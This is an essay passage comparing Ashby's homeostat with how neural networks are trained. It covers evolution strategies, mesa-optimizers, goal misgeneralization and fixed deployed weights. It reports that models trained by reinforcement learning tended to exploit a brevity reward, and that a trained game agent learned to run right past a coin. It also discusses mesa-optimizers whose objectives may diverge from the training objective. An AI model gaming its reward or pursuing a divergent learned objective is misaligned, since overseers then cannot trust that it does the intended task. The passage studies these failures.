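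Evolution strategies can also train a network from the beginning. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) reports training a language model that used only whole-number arithmetic, with up to 1,048,576 altered copies in each round. The model's prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, slightly better than the 3.58 of a network trained by gradient descent, although the two networks had different designs. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the weighted sum of the random changes approaches the true gradient as the number of weights in the network grows, provided the changes are small enough.

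### The criterion and the settings it selects

The homeostat most resembles training in that its successful settings don't record the test that selected them. The relay closes at 45 degrees, but a successful uniselector value, such as 0.3, contains no record of that limit. Similarly, a training program calculates a network's error outside the network and uses it to change the weights. The finished weights need not contain a description of the error or an instruction to reduce it.

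*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction central to its account of trained systems. It calls a system an optimizer only if the system searches internally among possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but its designers did the searching, not the cap. Similarly, a training program can be an optimizer even if the network it produces is not.

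By this definition, the homeostat's settled connections are like the bottle cap, because they return the magnets to the centre without comparing ways of doing it. The relays and uniselectors correspond imperfectly to the training program, because they search without ranking the candidates and, on a strict view, without representing an objective.

The analogy is weaker if the trained network is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues argued that training may produce such a network, which they called a mesa-optimizer, and that its objective may differ from the one used in training. Billions of weights may be able to encode a search procedure, which a few uniselector values cannot. In 2025, Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found internal representations of the moves it was going to make. Altering those representations changed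 what the network did. The homeostat shows that selection can produce goal-directed behaviour in a system that does not represent a goal, but it gives no reason to think that selection always works this way.

A network can also pass its test in training by a method that later fails. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a program on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. The reward had favoured both getting the coin and running to the right, because the training levels never separated the two.

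The two-unit homeostat can fail in a similar way. If the operator's connection is −2, the machine may settle at 0.8, a value that fails as soon as the operator changes the connection to 2. The search selected 0.8 because it worked under the conditions at the time. Ashby's alternating trial removed such values by changing the conditions during the search, and Langosco and colleagues similarly reduced the failures by moving the coin in a small share of the training levels. Their experiment does not establish that the program represented "the right-hand end" as a goal, since a habit of running right would produce the same behaviour.

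The criterion can also be wrong, as in the economy with unrecorded crimes. Qiu and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained models to give shorter answers. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless a penalty was added, whereas evolution strategies kept the models' behaviour reasonable. They suggest that evolution strategies need a whole neighbourhood of altered copies to score well, and that this is harder to achieve by a trick than a high score for one model. The homeostat lacks this safeguard because it stops searching at the first combination that meets its criterion.

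### Disconnecting the selector

The main difference is what happens after the search succeeds. The homeostat's relays stay connected, so if a setting later fails, a new search starts. A trained network usually goes into use with fixed weights, so its errors no longer change it. It is then like a homeostat with the wire to its uniselector cut, which still corrects small disturbances but cannot replace a setting that has stopped working. For example, the program that ran past the coin would keep doing so however many coins it missed.

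A language model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. The model can use earlier parts of a conversation to change its later answers, and an agent built on it can read an error message and try something else. These changes resemble the movements of the homeostat's magnets under one setting of the connections. They may be far more elaborate than anything the homeostat did, but the failure does not alter the weights they depend on.

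Ashby described a good reason to disconnect the selector in 1956, under the name "the method of models". The astronomers Le Verrier and Adams found Neptune in months by searching on paper, where a search by telescope might have taken a lifetime. Training likewise moves the search to a place where trials are quick and failures do little damage, whereas an ultrastable automatic pilot has to try its bad settings in flight. But the result of a search in a model is only as good as the match between the model and the world, and a fixed network cannot search again if they differ.

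*The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a position paper, recommends periodically training an agent's experience into its weights, which would in effect reconnect the selector. For agents that write software, it also proposes checking every 20 to 50 steps which requirements the program still fails. If the failures do not decrease over several checks, the agent should reformulate its goal or ask a person for help. Persistent failure thus triggers a response, as crossing a limit does in the homeostat, but the homeostat's uniselector neither revises the goal nor consults the operator.

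The same paper describes a fault that makes such agents more like Ashby's machine. An agent may receive the results of a failed test and then repeat its previous plan without using them. If its answers vary at random and it stops at the first program that passes, it is searching much as the homeostat did, although it keeps a program rather than a new set of weights. The paper recommends refusing further edits until the agent states a diagnosis of the failure.

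Other current work uses homeostasis without ultrastability. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that fits around an existing language model and regulates the model's behavior in conversation, for example when it repeats itself or starts defending its earlier statements. The controller follows fixed rules and does not retrain the model.

Li's memory program is closer to a test of ultrastability as a design principle, but its results are for synthetic patterns, and it performs no task in an environment that its own actions change.
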